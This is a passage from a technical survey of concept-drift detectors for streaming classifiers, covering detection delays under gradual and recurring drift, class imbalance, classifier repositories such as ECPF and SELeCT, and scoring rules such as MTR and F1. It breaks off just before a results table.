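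Residuals make the false-alarm rate easier to control, but they don't recover the evidence lost to correlation. If the error rate jumps to 20% with the same correlation, the average residual rises by only 0.05 instead of 0.1. The ratio of the squared shift to the variance is then 0.037, the same as for the original results with the tripled variance, compared with 0.11 for independent errors. With either method, three clustered results therefore provide about as much information as one independent result.

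An e-detector can also handle this example if its limit depends on the previous result. Its guarantee still holds with a limit of 5% after a correct prediction and 55% after an error, but the designer has to know both limits in advance. After the jump to 20%, evidence builds up about 2.5 times as slowly as with independent errors.

Scarce labels partly solve the problem, because the labelled predictions are further apart. Labelling a random tenth of the stream in the example reduces the correlation between successive labelled results from 0.5 to 0.09, and the variance multiplier from 3 to 1.2. This would help much less on the electricity data, where results hundreds of steps apart are still correlated.

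### More errors under the same rule

Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of ordinary inputs and 30% of difficult ones, and a fifth of the inputs are difficult, so its overall error rate is 10%. If the share of difficult inputs rises to three fifths, the error rate rises to 20%, although the rule linking inputs to labels is unchanged and the classifier is as good as before on each kind of input. This is virtual drift, and all five detectors respond to it as they would to real drift. In Oda's benchmark, such alarms occurred on streams where only the inputs changed.

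A change in how common each class is can have the same effect. A classifier that correctly labels 90% of positives and 70% of negatives has an error rate of 20% when half the examples are positive and 28% when a tenth are.

Prati and de Faria call this virtual drift, although the term is loose here. If the two classes overlap, a change in their proportions also changes the probability of each label for a given input, so a new decision threshold may help. Full retraining may be unnecessary because the classifier's accuracy on each class stays the same.

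They ran DDM on streams where only the class proportions changed. With the classifier above, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run was up to 70 percentage points higher than on a stationary stream. The chance did not increase with a classifier that was equally accurate on both classes, because its error rate doesn't depend on the class proportions.

A system can also analyse such an alarm afterwards. Prati and de Faria split the change in a performance score into a part due to accuracy on each class and a part due to the class proportions. In one test on artificial streams, the method correctly identified 93% of the alarms caused by changed proportions and 86% of those caused by a worse classifier. The test used a fixed classifier, independent errors and complete labels, so it gives little evidence about streams with the problems described above.

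### A new rule with few extra errors

A classifier that adapts very quickly may recover from real drift before the detector has enough evidence to signal it, so the drift can leave almost no trace in the error stream even if the error rate rises at first.

For example, if the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% and returns to 10% after 300 examples, Page-Hinkley's total of excess errors peaks at about 28, below its default threshold of 50, so it raises no alarm. A larger jump raises the total faster, but it may also make the classifier adapt faster.

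Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, tested this with an adaptive random forest of ten decision trees, each with its own ADWIN. When a tree's ADWIN detects drift, the forest replaces that tree. They also monitored the whole forest's errors with a separate detector, similar to Page-Hinkley but with a known normal error rate. With a threshold of 50, this detector found fewer than 1% of drifts of any size.

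With a threshold of 25, the monitor missed all drifts that raised the error rate by less than 11 percentage points, 8% of those that raised it by about 33 points and 96% of those that raised it by 50. Lowering the threshold to 8 let it reliably detect drifts above 15 points, but it then raised far too many false alarms when the stream contained noise.

Ordinary learning in the existing trees removed 98.6% of the extra errors, but replacing trees still affected detection. For a jump of 33 points and a threshold of 50, the monitor detected no drift in 100 runs with the normal forest and 49 when the researchers blocked all replacements.

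An ADWIN outside the forest did much better. When it tested after every example, as the ADWINs inside the forest did, it missed fewer than 5% of the drifts above 30 points. With the library's default of one test every 32 examples, it missed more than half of those above 35 points. Testing less often is harmless with a slow learner, but here it lets the forest recover before the outside ADWIN can detect the drift.

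Minato and colleagues argue that DDM, EDDM and the EWMA chart share the monitor's weakness, but they tested only EDDM of the three. The argument is doubtful for the EWMA chart, which needs only about three examples to detect a jump to 90% errors. A drift that the classifier adapts to within a few dozen examples also does little damage to accuracy, so missing it matters mainly to people who need to know that something has changed, such as a bank's fraud investigators.

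### Rare classes

When one class is rare, a classifier can fail on it completely while the overall error rate barely changes. Suppose 2% of payments are fraudulent and the classifier errs on 10% of each class. If it stops catching any fraud, its overall error rate rises from 10% to 11.8%. Suppose also that errors arrive at exactly their expected rates. If the change follows 100,000 stable payments, DDM needs about 12,100 more to detect it, and the classifier misses about 240 frauds in that time. If the change follows only 1,000 stable payments, DDM never detects it.

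DDM-OCI (Drift Detection Method for Online Class Imbalance) instead monitors the recall of the rare class. In the example, errors on fraudulent payments jump from 10% to 100%. A DDM that receives only fraudulent payments would raise the alarm after about 30 of them, which takes about 1,500 payments in all.

DDM-OCI misses drifts that leave the rare class's recall unchanged, as *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data* (2015) points out. That paper introduces Linear Four Rates, which monitors the recall and precision of each class. The method cannot detect every variant of concept drift, although the paper says it can. For example, a classifier might flag two equally large groups of payments, one correctly and one wrongly. If the labels of both groups flip, all four rates stay the same.

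Both methods also depend on the learner. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) used streams with one positive example for every nine negatives. With an ordinary ensemble of classifiers, DDM-OCI detected the drift in 16% of runs on one stream and never on others. Recall was sometimes already zero, so it could not fall. When the ensemble trained on extra copies of the rare examples, DDM-OCI detected the drift in every run of one test, after 473 examples on average, but raised about four false alarms per run. For changes in what each class looks like, the learner with no drift detector performed best, because false alarms kept resetting the others.

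Prati and de Faria also track each class separately. They keep a fading average of accuracy for each class and update it only when an example of that class arrives, so a change in class proportions does not shift it. They set the alarm threshold by simulation so that 5% of stationary runs contain a false alarm. For comparison, they ran a single DDM on all errors and a pair of DDMs, one for each class. The table gives average results on artificial streams. Its last two columns show how often each method detected a drop of 20 percentage points in accuracy on one class.

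| | Runs with a false alarm, no change | Extra false-alarm runs when class proportions change | Drop on negatives detected | Drop on positives detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DDM | 6.5% | +4.5 points | 93% | 41% |
| One DDM per class | 20.8% | −3.3 points | 96% | 79% |
| Fading average per class | 5.4% | −0.2 points | 86% | 53% |

Running a separate DDM for each class fixes the problem with class proportions and nearly doubles the detection of failures on positives. Part of that gain comes from raising more alarms overall, because the researchers left both versions at their default settings. Per-class versions of ADWIN and Page-Hinkley raised almost no alarms.

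No per-class method can avoid the shortage of rare examples. On streams of 1,000 examples with a drift halfway through, the fading average detected the drop on positives in 85% of runs when half the examples were positive. When 5% were positive, about 25 positives arrived after the drift, and it detected the drop in 19% of runs. Late labels make the shortage worse when the rare class also takes longest to confirm, as fraud does.

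Results on artificial data may not carry over to real streams either. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* found that results on the two disagreed strongly when classes were imbalanced, both for detectors that use errors and for those that use inputs.

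## Gradual and recurring drift

Most of the delays calculated so far are for an error rate that jumps to a new level and stays there. In gradual drift, the error rate climbs over hundreds or thousands of examples, and in recurring drift it can rise and fall many times.

### Why a slow rise is hard to detect

Every detector builds its reference, such as DDM's lowest past error rate or Page-Hinkley's running mean, from the stream it monitors. After a jump, every new result differs from the reference by the full size of the change. During a slow rise, the first results barely differ from the reference, and they become part of it before the difference grows large.

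Suppose a classifier's error rate is p0 for n examples and then rises by an amount a with each example. After k more examples, the classifier has made about ak²/2 more errors than it would have at the old rate. Because this number grows with the square of k, most of the evidence of drift comes from the later examples.

For DDM, the extra errors raise the overall error rate by about ak²/(2n), and the alarm needs a rise of about 2√(p0(1 − p0)/n). Setting the two equal gives

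k ≈ 2(p0(1 − p0)n)^(1/4)/√a.

The delay grows with the fourth root of the quiet period, so a quiet period 100 times as long makes the delay about three times as long. For a jump, the delay grows with the square root.

Page-Hinkley adds up the extra errors directly and subtracts its allowance δ for each example. After a long quiet period the running mean hardly moves, so the alarm comes when

ak²/2 − δk = λ.

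With the default δ of 0.005 and λ of 50, Page-Hinkley takes about 510 examples to signal drift when the monitored mean rises by a = 0.0004 per example, and about 1,050 when a = 0.0001. The default forgetting factor adds fewer than 20 examples to either figure.

For ADWIN, the best place to split the window is about a third of the way into the rise. The newer part then holds the last 2k/3 results, and its average exceeds the old error rate by about 2ak/3. ADWIN treats the first third of the rise as old data. Ignoring the second term of the practical threshold, the alarm comes at

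k ≈ 1.5 × (2σ² ln(2/δ'))^(1/3) × a^(−2/3).

The second term adds another 10% to 20%. Because of the exponent on a, the speed of the drift affects ADWIN's delay more than that of DDM or Page-Hinkley. If a rise is eight times slower, the delay becomes four times as long for ADWIN and about 2.8 times as long for the other two.

The table gives the delays for a classifier with a 10% error rate, calculated on the expected path without these simplifications. The rise continues until the alarm, and ADWIN tests after every example with δ = 0.002.

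| Examples from the start of the rise to the alarm | a = 0.0004, n = 1,000 | a = 0.0004, n = 100,000 | a = 0.0001, n = 1,000 | a = 0.0001, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 365 | 980 | 875 | 1,970 |
| Page-Hinkley | 550 | 510 | 1,190 | 1,050 |
| ADWIN | 450 | 390 | 1,220 | 930 |

DDM is the fastest of the three detectors after a short quiet period and the slowest after a long one. At the steeper slope, DDM and ADWIN are equally fast when the quiet period lasts about 2,200 examples. After a long quiet period, ADWIN is faster than Page-Hinkley at both slopes in the table, but Page-Hinkley is faster when the rise is below about 0.00003 per example, or three percentage points per thousand examples.

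A longer detection delay does not always mean more mistakes. After a long quiet period, DDM raises the alarm once the classifier has made about 2√(p0(1 − p0)n) extra errors, regardless of how quickly they accumulate. With n = 100,000, that is about 190 extra errors for the jump to 20% and for both slopes. Page-Hinkley raises the alarm after a little over 50 in each case. With ADWIN, the number rises as the drift slows, from 28 for the jump to 30 for the steeper slope and 43 for the gentler one.

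EDDM signals drift after a fixed proportional change in its statistic, so its delay grows with the square root of the quiet period for as long as the rise lasts. The EWMA chart seems much faster. Interpolating between its average times to alarm at constant error rates gives an average delay of about 115 examples for the steeper slope and 180 for the gentler one. However, the chart raises a false alarm about every 270 examples, and the error rate is still below 12% after 180 examples on the gentler slope, so most of those alarms would be little more than chance.

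Khan and Sadaoui report that RDDM detects more of the gradual drifts than DDM does, and detects them earlier. This follows from the formula, because RDDM keeps n between 7,000 and 40,000 and needs a smaller rise above the minimum. At the steeper slope, its delay is roughly 400 to 620 examples, while DDM's is 980 after 100,000 quiet examples and keeps growing.

### Testing the formulas against the 2007 experiment

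Bifet and Gavaldà compared DDM with ADWIN on gradual drift in the paper that introduced ADWIN. Each artificial stream had an error rate of 20% until the last 1,000 examples, when the rate rose steadily. They set ADWIN's δ so that both detectors had the same false positive rate.

At a slope of 0.0004 after about 9,000 drift-free examples, the formula predicts that DDM will take about 620 examples to raise the alarm. The fuller calculation gives 640, and the measured average was 607. These agree well, though the measured average is probably a little low because it excludes runs in which DDM had not raised the alarm by the end of the stream.

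After about a million examples without drift, the formula predicts a delay of 2,000 examples, twice as many as remained in the stream. DDM detected 5% of the changes and ADWIN detected 83%, although the error rate reached 60% by the end of these streams, three times its normal level.

On the expected path, ADWIN with δ = 0.002 would detect every one of these changes after about 455 examples. It missed 17% of them, perhaps because matching DDM's false positive rate, which is low so late in a stream, required a much smaller δ.

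On short streams DDM did better than ADWIN, which again matches the calculations. With a 20% error rate and only 1,000 stable examples before the rise, DDM needs about 435 examples to detect it and ADWIN about 515. The experiment therefore supports using ADWIN for concepts that last tens of thousands of examples or more, and DDM for shorter ones. The noise in these streams was independent by design, so the experiment doesn't show how either detector handles a slow rise in errors that come in bursts.

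### A capped window can miss a slow rise altogether

ADWIN's advantage depends on a window that can grow. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared policies for deciding when to retrain a linear classifier and called ADWIN blind to gradual drift. Each artificial stream in the study had 10,000 examples, and the rule linking inputs to labels changed from example 5,000, either at once or over the next 1,000 examples. A policy could retrain the model between 5 and 20 times.

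When the model learned nothing between retrainings, accuracy after a gradual drift averaged 0.552 with retraining triggered by ADWIN, 0.712 with retraining on a fixed schedule, and 0.501 without retraining. ADWIN used only 30% of its available retrainings during gradual drift. Dasari attributes this to the slow increase in errors, which never creates a sharp contrast between two parts of the window.

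ADWIN's window size, which the paper lists as 500, may explain the result more specifically. The model erred on about 24% of examples before the drift and about 51% after it, so the gradual change raises the error rate by roughly 0.027 percentage points per example. If 500 is the window's maximum length, the expected error rates in its two parts can never differ by more than about seven percentage points, wherever ADWIN splits it, because the window drops old results as the error rate rises. The threshold is at least 22 points. With an unlimited window, ADWIN would have compared the rise with 5,000 earlier results and raised the alarm after about 600 examples.

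Under the same cap, an abrupt jump of 27 points only just exceeds the threshold, which fits Dasari's observation that ADWIN detected no abrupt drift on some streams. The result is a good warning about short windows but weak evidence against ADWIN as Bifet and Gavaldà designed it.

In one phase of the study, ADWIN triggered no retraining in any of 27 gradual-drift runs when the model also learned from every example. As with the adaptive random forest, the model adapted too quickly for much evidence of drift to build up.

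### ECDD on a short transition

Ross and colleagues designed ECDD for abrupt changes but included one test with gradual drift. They kept the GAUSS and SINE streams stationary for 200 examples, then steadily raised the probability of a switched label from 0 to 1 over the next 100. They set every detector to an ARL0 of 400. The table gives average accuracy.

| | GAUSS, linear classifier | SINE, linear classifier | GAUSS, nearest neighbour | SINE, nearest neighbour |
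|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDD with warning | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Paired classifier | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| SPRT | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The paired classifier won clearly on SINE with the nearest-neighbour learner, by 0.87 to 0.82, but the two were within 0.01 of each other on the abrupt version of that stream. Ross and colleagues conclude that the paired classifier is better where drift may be gradual, although it needs much more computation and offers no control over false alarms.

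Some of the drop in accuracy from the abrupt version is unavoidable. Labels are random halfway through the transition, and even a perfect classifier would average only 75% accuracy over the transition's 100 examples. If the streams were again 400 examples long, this alone would lower overall accuracy by about six points.

The paper doesn't explain why the nearest-neighbour learner suffered most with ECDD. A likely reason is that the chart raises its alarm too early. The error rate rises by almost a percentage point per example, so the alarm probably comes about 30 examples into the transition, when most labels still follow the old rule. The new model then learns from the remaining 70 examples, many of which have old labels. A linear classifier averages over these examples, but a nearest-neighbour classifier stores each one and uses it whenever a new point falls nearby. An early alarm can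 therefore be worse than a slightly later one if the system retrains only once.

In some standard artificial streams, the concept changes continuously, for example when the boundary between two classes keeps rotating. Ross and colleagues expect none of the detectors they compared to do well on such streams, and suggest using an ensemble of classifiers instead.

### Detectors keep no memory of earlier concepts

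In *Recurrent Concept Drifts on Data Streams*, Gunasekara, Pfahringer and colleagues distinguish concepts that return at regular intervals, such as seasons, from those that return at random. A concept may also return only in part, or slightly changed each time. In an industrial roller mill, one of their examples, an earlier concept can return when the operators go back to an earlier way of regulating the machine.

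None of the five detectors can identify when an earlier concept has returned, because they discard old results after an alarm. If winter returns for the fifth time, the system goes through the full detection delay again and then trains a new model on a concept it has already learned four times.

The return of an earlier concept can also lower the error rate. Suppose a model trained on one concept does badly on a second, but the detector raises no alarm before the first concept comes back. Errors then fall to their old level. A one-sided detector does not react to the fall, which is useful here because the old model is still in place. A two-sided detector such as ADWIN may raise an alarm, and the system would then discard the right model just as it became useful again. Minato and colleagues note that Page-Hinkley in River, another Python library for data streams, is also two-sided by default.

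### Fast cycles disappear into the average

If concepts alternate quickly, a detector may never notice them. Suppose that the error rate starts at 10%, switches to 20%, and keeps alternating in blocks of equal length. On the expected path, a detector raises an alarm only if the blocks are at least this long:

| Detector | Shortest block that leads to an alarm |
|---|---|
| DDM | about 170 examples |
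| ADWIN, δ = 0.002 | about 670 |
| Page-Hinkley, default δ and λ, no forgetting | about 780 |

With shorter blocks, the detector's reference settles near the overall average of 15%. Each new block then differs from it by only five points and ends before enough evidence builds up, so the pattern becomes less likely to be detected with every cycle. The detector then uses 15% as the classifier's normal error rate, although a separate model for each concept might do much better.

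Bifet and Gavaldà's 2007 paper shows the same effect in ADWIN's estimate of the current error rate when the true rate follows a triangular wave. With a period of 128 examples, ADWIN's estimate was wrong by 0.15 on average, only slightly better than the 0.16 for very long fixed windows. A very long window always gives roughly the average of the wave, which is wrong by a quarter of the wave's full swing on average, so an error of 0.16 implies a swing of about 0.64.

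If a wave of that size is centred on 0.5 and δ is 0.002, its period must be at least about 465 examples for the expected path to produce a cut. The task is also hard for any method that averages recent results, because a short window is noisy and a longer one lags. Even with the best fixed length, about 16 results, the estimate would be off by about 0.11.

### Keeping old classifiers for reuse

The usual remedy is to store earlier classifiers. A detector still decides when to switch, but after an alarm the system checks whether a stored classifier fits the new data before training another. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) adds that recognising a recurring concept can be useful in itself, because it lets people track when each concept occurs.

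Anderson, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams*, describe a system of this kind called ECPF (Enhanced Concept Profiling Framework). It extends the cycle of warning and alarm as follows:

1. At a warning, besides storing examples, it stops training its classifiers until the warning passes.
2. At an alarm, it saves the current classifier in the repository.
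3. It tests every stored classifier on the stored examples and makes a copy of the most accurate one. The original stays as it was, in case the choice is wrong.
4. It trains a new classifier on the same examples.
5. It runs the copy and the new classifier side by side, trains both, and uses the predictions of whichever has been more accurate since the alarm.

To limit the size of the repository, ECPF merges two classifiers when they are right or wrong on the same examples at least 95% of the time. It also deletes classifiers that have gone unused for many drifts.

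Anderson and colleagues tested ECPF on artificial streams in which three to five concepts recurred in a fixed order, with 400 abrupt changes, one every 2,500 examples. They compared it with an adaptive random forest, which discards the trees it replaces. The table gives accuracy in percent. MagSeed is a variant of SEED with a warning level. For the last column, the researchers signalled every drift to ECPF exactly 60 examples after it happened.

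| Stream | Adaptive random forest | ECPF with HDDM_A | ECPF with RDDM | ECPF with MagSeed | ECPF, drifts signalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal | 69.9 | 82.2 | 83.9 | 79.2 | 87.7 |
| CIRCLES | 94.9 | 93.4 | 95.5 | 94.2 | 95.8 |
| LED | 61.8 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 71.4 | 73.1 |
| RandomRBF | 89.4 | 83.1 | 85.4 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| STAGGER | 99.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.5 |

Reuse helped a great deal on Agrawal and LED, but the forest did better on RandomRBF even when ECPF had perfect drift detection. The comparison doesn't include ECPF without its repository, so it can't separate the benefit of reuse from other differences between one tree and a forest. RCD, an older system that also stores classifiers, reached only 65.4% on Agrawal, so reuse alone does not guarantee a gain.

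False alarms did little harm. On all five streams, RDDM raised more alarms than there were drifts, yet it was more accurate than the more cautious HDDM_A. On CIRCLES, RDDM raised 809 alarms and HDDM_A raised 167. The repository probably explains why the extra alarms did so little harm. After a false alarm, ECPF has just saved the current classifier, so it can pick that classifier again and lose almost nothing. A more sensitive setting therefore seems better when a repository is available, but only up to a point. MagSeed raised 689 to 1,052 alarms per stream and was less accurate than RDDM on all five.

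On eight real datasets, the forest was usually the most accurate method, with ECPF second and within four percentage points of it. ECPF took less than a sixth of the forest's time. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that ECPF beats the forest only on artificial streams with abrupt drift and distinct concepts, and that the real datasets may contain few concepts that actually recur.

ECPF also needs a detector with a warning level, which Page-Hinkley and ADWIN lack.

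### When recalling a concept beats relearning it

A stored classifier helps only while a new one would still be learning. *Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this, using a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that makes predictions from a set of labelled rows without further training. A system adapts the model by changing only the rows. It remembers a concept by keeping some of its rows, and relearns it by emptying the set after an alarm and waiting for new ones.

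Suppose that the concept returns for J batches of B examples each, that the stored rows give an accuracy of a_s, and that a fresh set gives a(jB) after j batches. The average gain from recall is then about

(1/J) × the sum of a_s − a(jB) over j = 1, …, J − 1, leaving out any negative terms.

If a concept lasts J batches, the first batch can change average accuracy by at most 1/J. Suppose the stored rows give 90% accuracy, while a fresh set reaches 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% after its first four batches of 100 and 90% from then on. The differences add up to 0.65, so recalling the stored rows raises average accuracy by 6.5 percentage points if the concept lasts ten batches, but by only 0.65 points if it lasts a hundred.

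The formula assumes that the stored rows come from a single concept and that the system quickly identifies the better set. In controlled tests, the model needed only 50 rows to learn some concepts and more than 1,000 to learn others. About 200 rows were enough on the usual artificial streams, including SINE and STAGGER. On these streams, in the first five batches after a concept returned, a window of recent rows gave accuracies between 17% and 51%, emptying the set at a DDM alarm gave 81% to 88%, and rows stored from the concept's earlier visits gave at least 99%. The advantage of stored rows over resetting lasts only a few batches, so a repository can improve accuracy only slightly on many popular benchmarks.

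In another test, Wu and colleagues stored rows in segments of 500. When the segments lined up with the changes of concept, recall beat resetting by 3.09 percentage points. When each change came 200 rows into a segment, recall did worse than resetting by 3.67 points, because the stored rows mixed two conflicting rules. Realigning the segments restored a gain of 3.01 points.

Detection delay causes the same kind of contamination. In the long version of the running example, DDM's warning comes 959 examples after the change, so a system that keeps training until the warning trains its old classifier on 959 examples of the new concept just before storing it. Under gradual drift, no single point separates the old concept's examples from the new one's.

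Their own method, MICE, looks for changes by comparing the error rate on at most the last 300 rows with that on at most 500 rows before them. Even when both windows are full, it detects a change only if the two rates differ by at least 13.6 percentage points. A steadily rising error rate that followed its expected value would have to rise by more than about 0.00034 per example to produce that difference. To guard against missed changes, MICE also closes a segment after about 500 rows and mixes its predictions with those from recent rows. It beat resetting on 70 of 72 artificial streams. On 29 real streams it had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared, and it beat the plain window of recent rows on 24.

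Keeping all the past data is a cruder way to remember old concepts. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) finds that periodically retraining on an ever larger dataset often works well, and questions whether a detector is needed when it does. This strategy should cope with recurring drift when the inputs indicate which concept applies, for example when temperature is one of the features, but it should do badly when identical inputs have opposite labels in different concepts.

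### Returns that raise no alarm

Most methods that store old classifiers search them only after an alarm, and the return of an earlier concept may not trigger one. Halstead, Koh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* that a stored classifier can become the best choice without the current one getting any worse. For example, if the current classifier errs on 20% of predictions before and after a change, its error stream looks stationary, even if a stored classifier would now err on only 5%.

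Searching the repository after every example and taking the best match would solve this, but the choice would then flip back and forth with the noise. Each classifier would learn from examples of several concepts and stop representing any of them well. Halstead and colleagues' system, SELeCT, scores every stored classifier after each example instead. The score combines two things:

- how closely the recent data resemble the data on which that classifier was previously active, and
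- how often the stream has moved from the current concept to that one before.

SELeCT switches classifiers only when another classifier's recent scores exceed the current one's by a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. It chooses the windows for this comparison much as ADWIN does. A drift detector still influences the switch, because SELeCT keeps separate transition counts for periods with and without signs of drift, but no single alarm decides it.

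They measured performance with kappa, which is accuracy corrected for chance agreement. The table gives results for some of their seven datasets, each with its concepts repeated three times. FiCSUM, the system from the fingerprinting paper, searches its repository only after an alarm. The "ideal" system always switches to the right classifier 100 examples after each drift.

| Dataset | One tree, no adaptation | FiCSUM | SELeCT | Ideal |
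|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects at six temperatures (AQS) | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Random decision trees (TREE) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Survey answers by age group (CMC) | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Simulated air quality (WIND) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

On CMC and WIND even the ideal system gained little, so no method of recalling concepts could have helped much. Halstead and colleagues found that recall mattered more as they made the concepts in TREE harder to learn, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' formula. RCD did worse than the single tree on five of the seven datasets. The researchers chose SELeCT's settings using CMC and one other dataset, which gives it a small advantage on those two.

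They also varied the length of the transition, which combines gradual and recurring drift. On the insect data, FiCSUM's kappa was 0.93 with abrupt changes, 0.90 when each change took 500 examples and 0.76 when it took 2,500. SELeCT's figures were 0.94, 0.93 and 0.87, and the ideal system's were 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. With the longest transitions, FiCSUM was 0.14 below the ideal system and SELeCT was 0.03 below.

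## Comparisons that score the alarms

An experimenter can tell a true alarm from a false one only by knowing when the drift happened. Real streams seldom come with that information, so researchers obtain it in other ways:

- They generate the whole stream. In SEA, a common artificial stream, the label depends on whether the sum of two numbers exceeds a threshold, and the researcher moves the threshold at a chosen example.
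- They generate only the error stream, as random 0s and 1s whose error rate starts to rise at a known point.
- They take real data and alter it from a chosen example onwards.
- They record real data under controlled conditions. The INSECTS streams come from insects recorded while the temperature followed a set profile, so the change points are known.

### MTFA, MTD, MDR and MTR

Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *CD-MOA*, brought together three measures that are still in use:

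- Mean time between false alarms (MTFA) is the average number of examples from one false alarm to the next. On a stationary stream it is the same as ARL0.
- Mean time to detection (MTD) is the average delay, counting only the drifts that the detector found.
- Missed-detection rate (MDR) is the share of drifts that it did not find.

Each measure is easy to satisfy alone. A detector that raises an alarm at every example finds every drift, and one that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, as *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) points out. Bifet and colleagues therefore combined the three into the mean time ratio, where higher is better:

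MTR = (MTFA/MTD) × (1 − MDR).

The ratio is undefined when a detector raises fewer than two false alarms, as a good detector should. It can also rise when a detector misses drifts, because the mean delay leaves out the hard drifts that were missed. In the 2013 experiment, ADWIN found only 13% of the changes that came after 1,000 quiet examples, with a mean delay of 111 examples, and its MTR was 6,150. When the changes came after 10,000 quiet examples, ADWIN found all of them, with a mean delay of 1,063 examples, and its MTR fell to 5,003.

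### Acceptance windows and repeated alarms

Suppose a stream of 10,000 examples has one abrupt drift at example 5,000, and a detector raises alarms at examples 2,000, 5,300, 5,600, 5,900 and 8,500. The number of false alarms depends on the scoring rule.

Bifet and colleagues count the first alarm after a drift as correct, however late it comes, and every other alarm as false. Cerqueira and colleagues use an acceptance window, which runs from the drift to a maximum delay after it. They count every alarm inside the window as correct and every alarm outside it as false. For gradual drift, the window opens when the transition starts and closes one maximum delay after the transition ends. Iovine and colleagues also use a window but count only the first alarm in it as correct. They ignore the later ones, which they call repeated alarms, because these usually belong to the same spell of poor accuracy.

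Cerqueira and colleagues summarise the result with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of drifts found). Iovine and colleagues multiply three numbers between 0 and 1 to get a score called M1. These are the share of drifts found, the share of non-repeated alarms that are correct, and one minus the delay as a fraction of the window. The five alarms above then score as follows:

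| Scoring rule | Correct | False | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bifet and colleagues, no window | 1 | 4 | MTR 7.2 |
| Cerqueira and colleagues, window of 1,000 | 3 | 2 | F1 0.75 |
| Cerqueira and colleagues, window of 500 | 1 | 4 | F1 0.33 |
| Iovine and colleagues, window of 1,000 | 1, plus 2 repeated | 2 | M1 0.23 |
| Iovine and colleagues, window of 500 | 1 | 4 | M1 0.08 |

Some detectors raise far more repeat alarms than this. Minato and colleagues report 86 alarms on a real stream with a single drift. Under the 2013 rule, at least 85 of them count as false.

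Some measures don't use a window. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) uses the average distance from each alarm to the nearest drift, which is 1,660 examples here, and the average distance from each drift to the nearest alarm, which is 300 examples. A third measure compares the number of alarms with the number of drifts.

Studies also define "false-alarm rate" differently. Bifet and colleagues use it for the number of false alarms per example, and Iovine and colleagues for the share of non-repeated alarms that are false. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* uses it for the share of drift-free batches that the detector flags, and Oda's benchmark apparently uses it for the share of runs with at least one false alarm.

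### The 2013 baseline: simulated errors

Bifet and colleagues tested all five classic detectors and a cumulative sum test on simulated error streams. The error rate stayed at 20% for a set number of examples and then rose by 0.0001 per example. They averaged the results over 100 runs and measured the mean time between false alarms (MTFA) on separate streams with no change.

| | Examples between false alarms | Delay after 10,000 quiet examples | Delay after 1,000,000 | MTR after 10,000 | MTR after 1,000,000 |
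|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 5,315,789 | 1,063 | 1,045 | 5,003 | 5,087 |
| Page-Hinkley | 3,884,615 | 1,320 | 1,432 | 2,942 | 2,713 |
| DDM | 1,905,660 | 2,557 | 42,150 | 745 | 45 |
| CUSUM | 59,133 | 902 | 917 | 66 | 64 |
| EDDM | 37,146 | 1,318 | 43,410 | 28 | 1 |
| EWMA chart | 375 | 226 | 217 | 2 | 2 |

ADWIN has the best ratio, and its delay does not grow with the quiet period, as the earlier calculations suggested. The EWMA chart is the fastest, with a delay of 217 examples, but this means little because it raises a false alarm every 375 examples.

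The formula for gradual drift gives a delay of about 1,300 examples when drift starts after 10,000 examples and 4,000 when it starts after a million, but DDM's actual delays are much longer. The early luck described in the DDM section probably explains the gap. After 42,150 examples of drift, the overall error rate has risen by about three percentage points, whereas a rise of less than a tenth of a point would trigger an alarm if the minimum were recent. Many of the runs must therefore have been using a minimum from the first few hundred or thousand examples.

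The rows for Page-Hinkley and CUSUM are harder to reconcile. As printed in the paper, the two rules are the same test in different notation, and both used an allowance of 0.005 and a threshold of 50, yet one raised false alarms 66 times as often as the other. CUSUM's figure of 59,133 is close to the ARL0 of 60,000 given by the formula in the Page-Hinkley section for a 20% error rate, so the row labelled CUSUM behaves like the textbook Page-Hinkley test.

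The figures in the row labelled Page-Hinkley fit a variant of the test that multiplies the running total by 0.9999 at each step and never compares it with its lowest value. During a quiet period, the total sinks towards −0.005/0.0001 = −50, so it has to climb by 100 to reach the threshold. That would give a delay of about 1,450 examples after a million quiet ones and a false alarm about every 4 million, close to the measured 1,432 and 3.9 million. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, but it matters for newer benchmarks. The 2013 framework extends MOA, and both Cerqueira and colleagues and Iovine and colleagues ran their detectors through CapyMOA, which builds on MOA. If the code is unchanged, their Page-Hinkley is slower to detect drift and raises fewer alarms than the published test.

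### Injected drift in seven real datasets

Cerqueira and colleagues wanted known drift points without giving up real data. They took seven datasets with 8,563 to 100,000 examples, including the New South Wales electricity data and Forest Covertype, and shuffled each one to remove any drift it already contained. From a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through, they altered the examples in one of four ways:

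- Feature filtering drops every example in which one chosen feature is above its median.
- Feature permutation reorders the input columns.
- Class prior drift randomly drops examples of one class.
- Label swap gives every example of one class the label of another.

Each change happened either at once or over a transition of 500 to 2,500 examples, and the maximum delay was as long as the transition. Every combination ran 50 times with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive.

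They tuned each detector for one dataset by trying 30 random settings on the other six and keeping the one with the best F1. This prevents a detector from benefiting from settings chosen on its own test data. Their results tables cover 14 detectors. EDDM is in the paper's list of methods but not in these tables. This table gives the average F1 for abrupt drift for the three overall leaders, the remaining four classic detectors and CUSUM:

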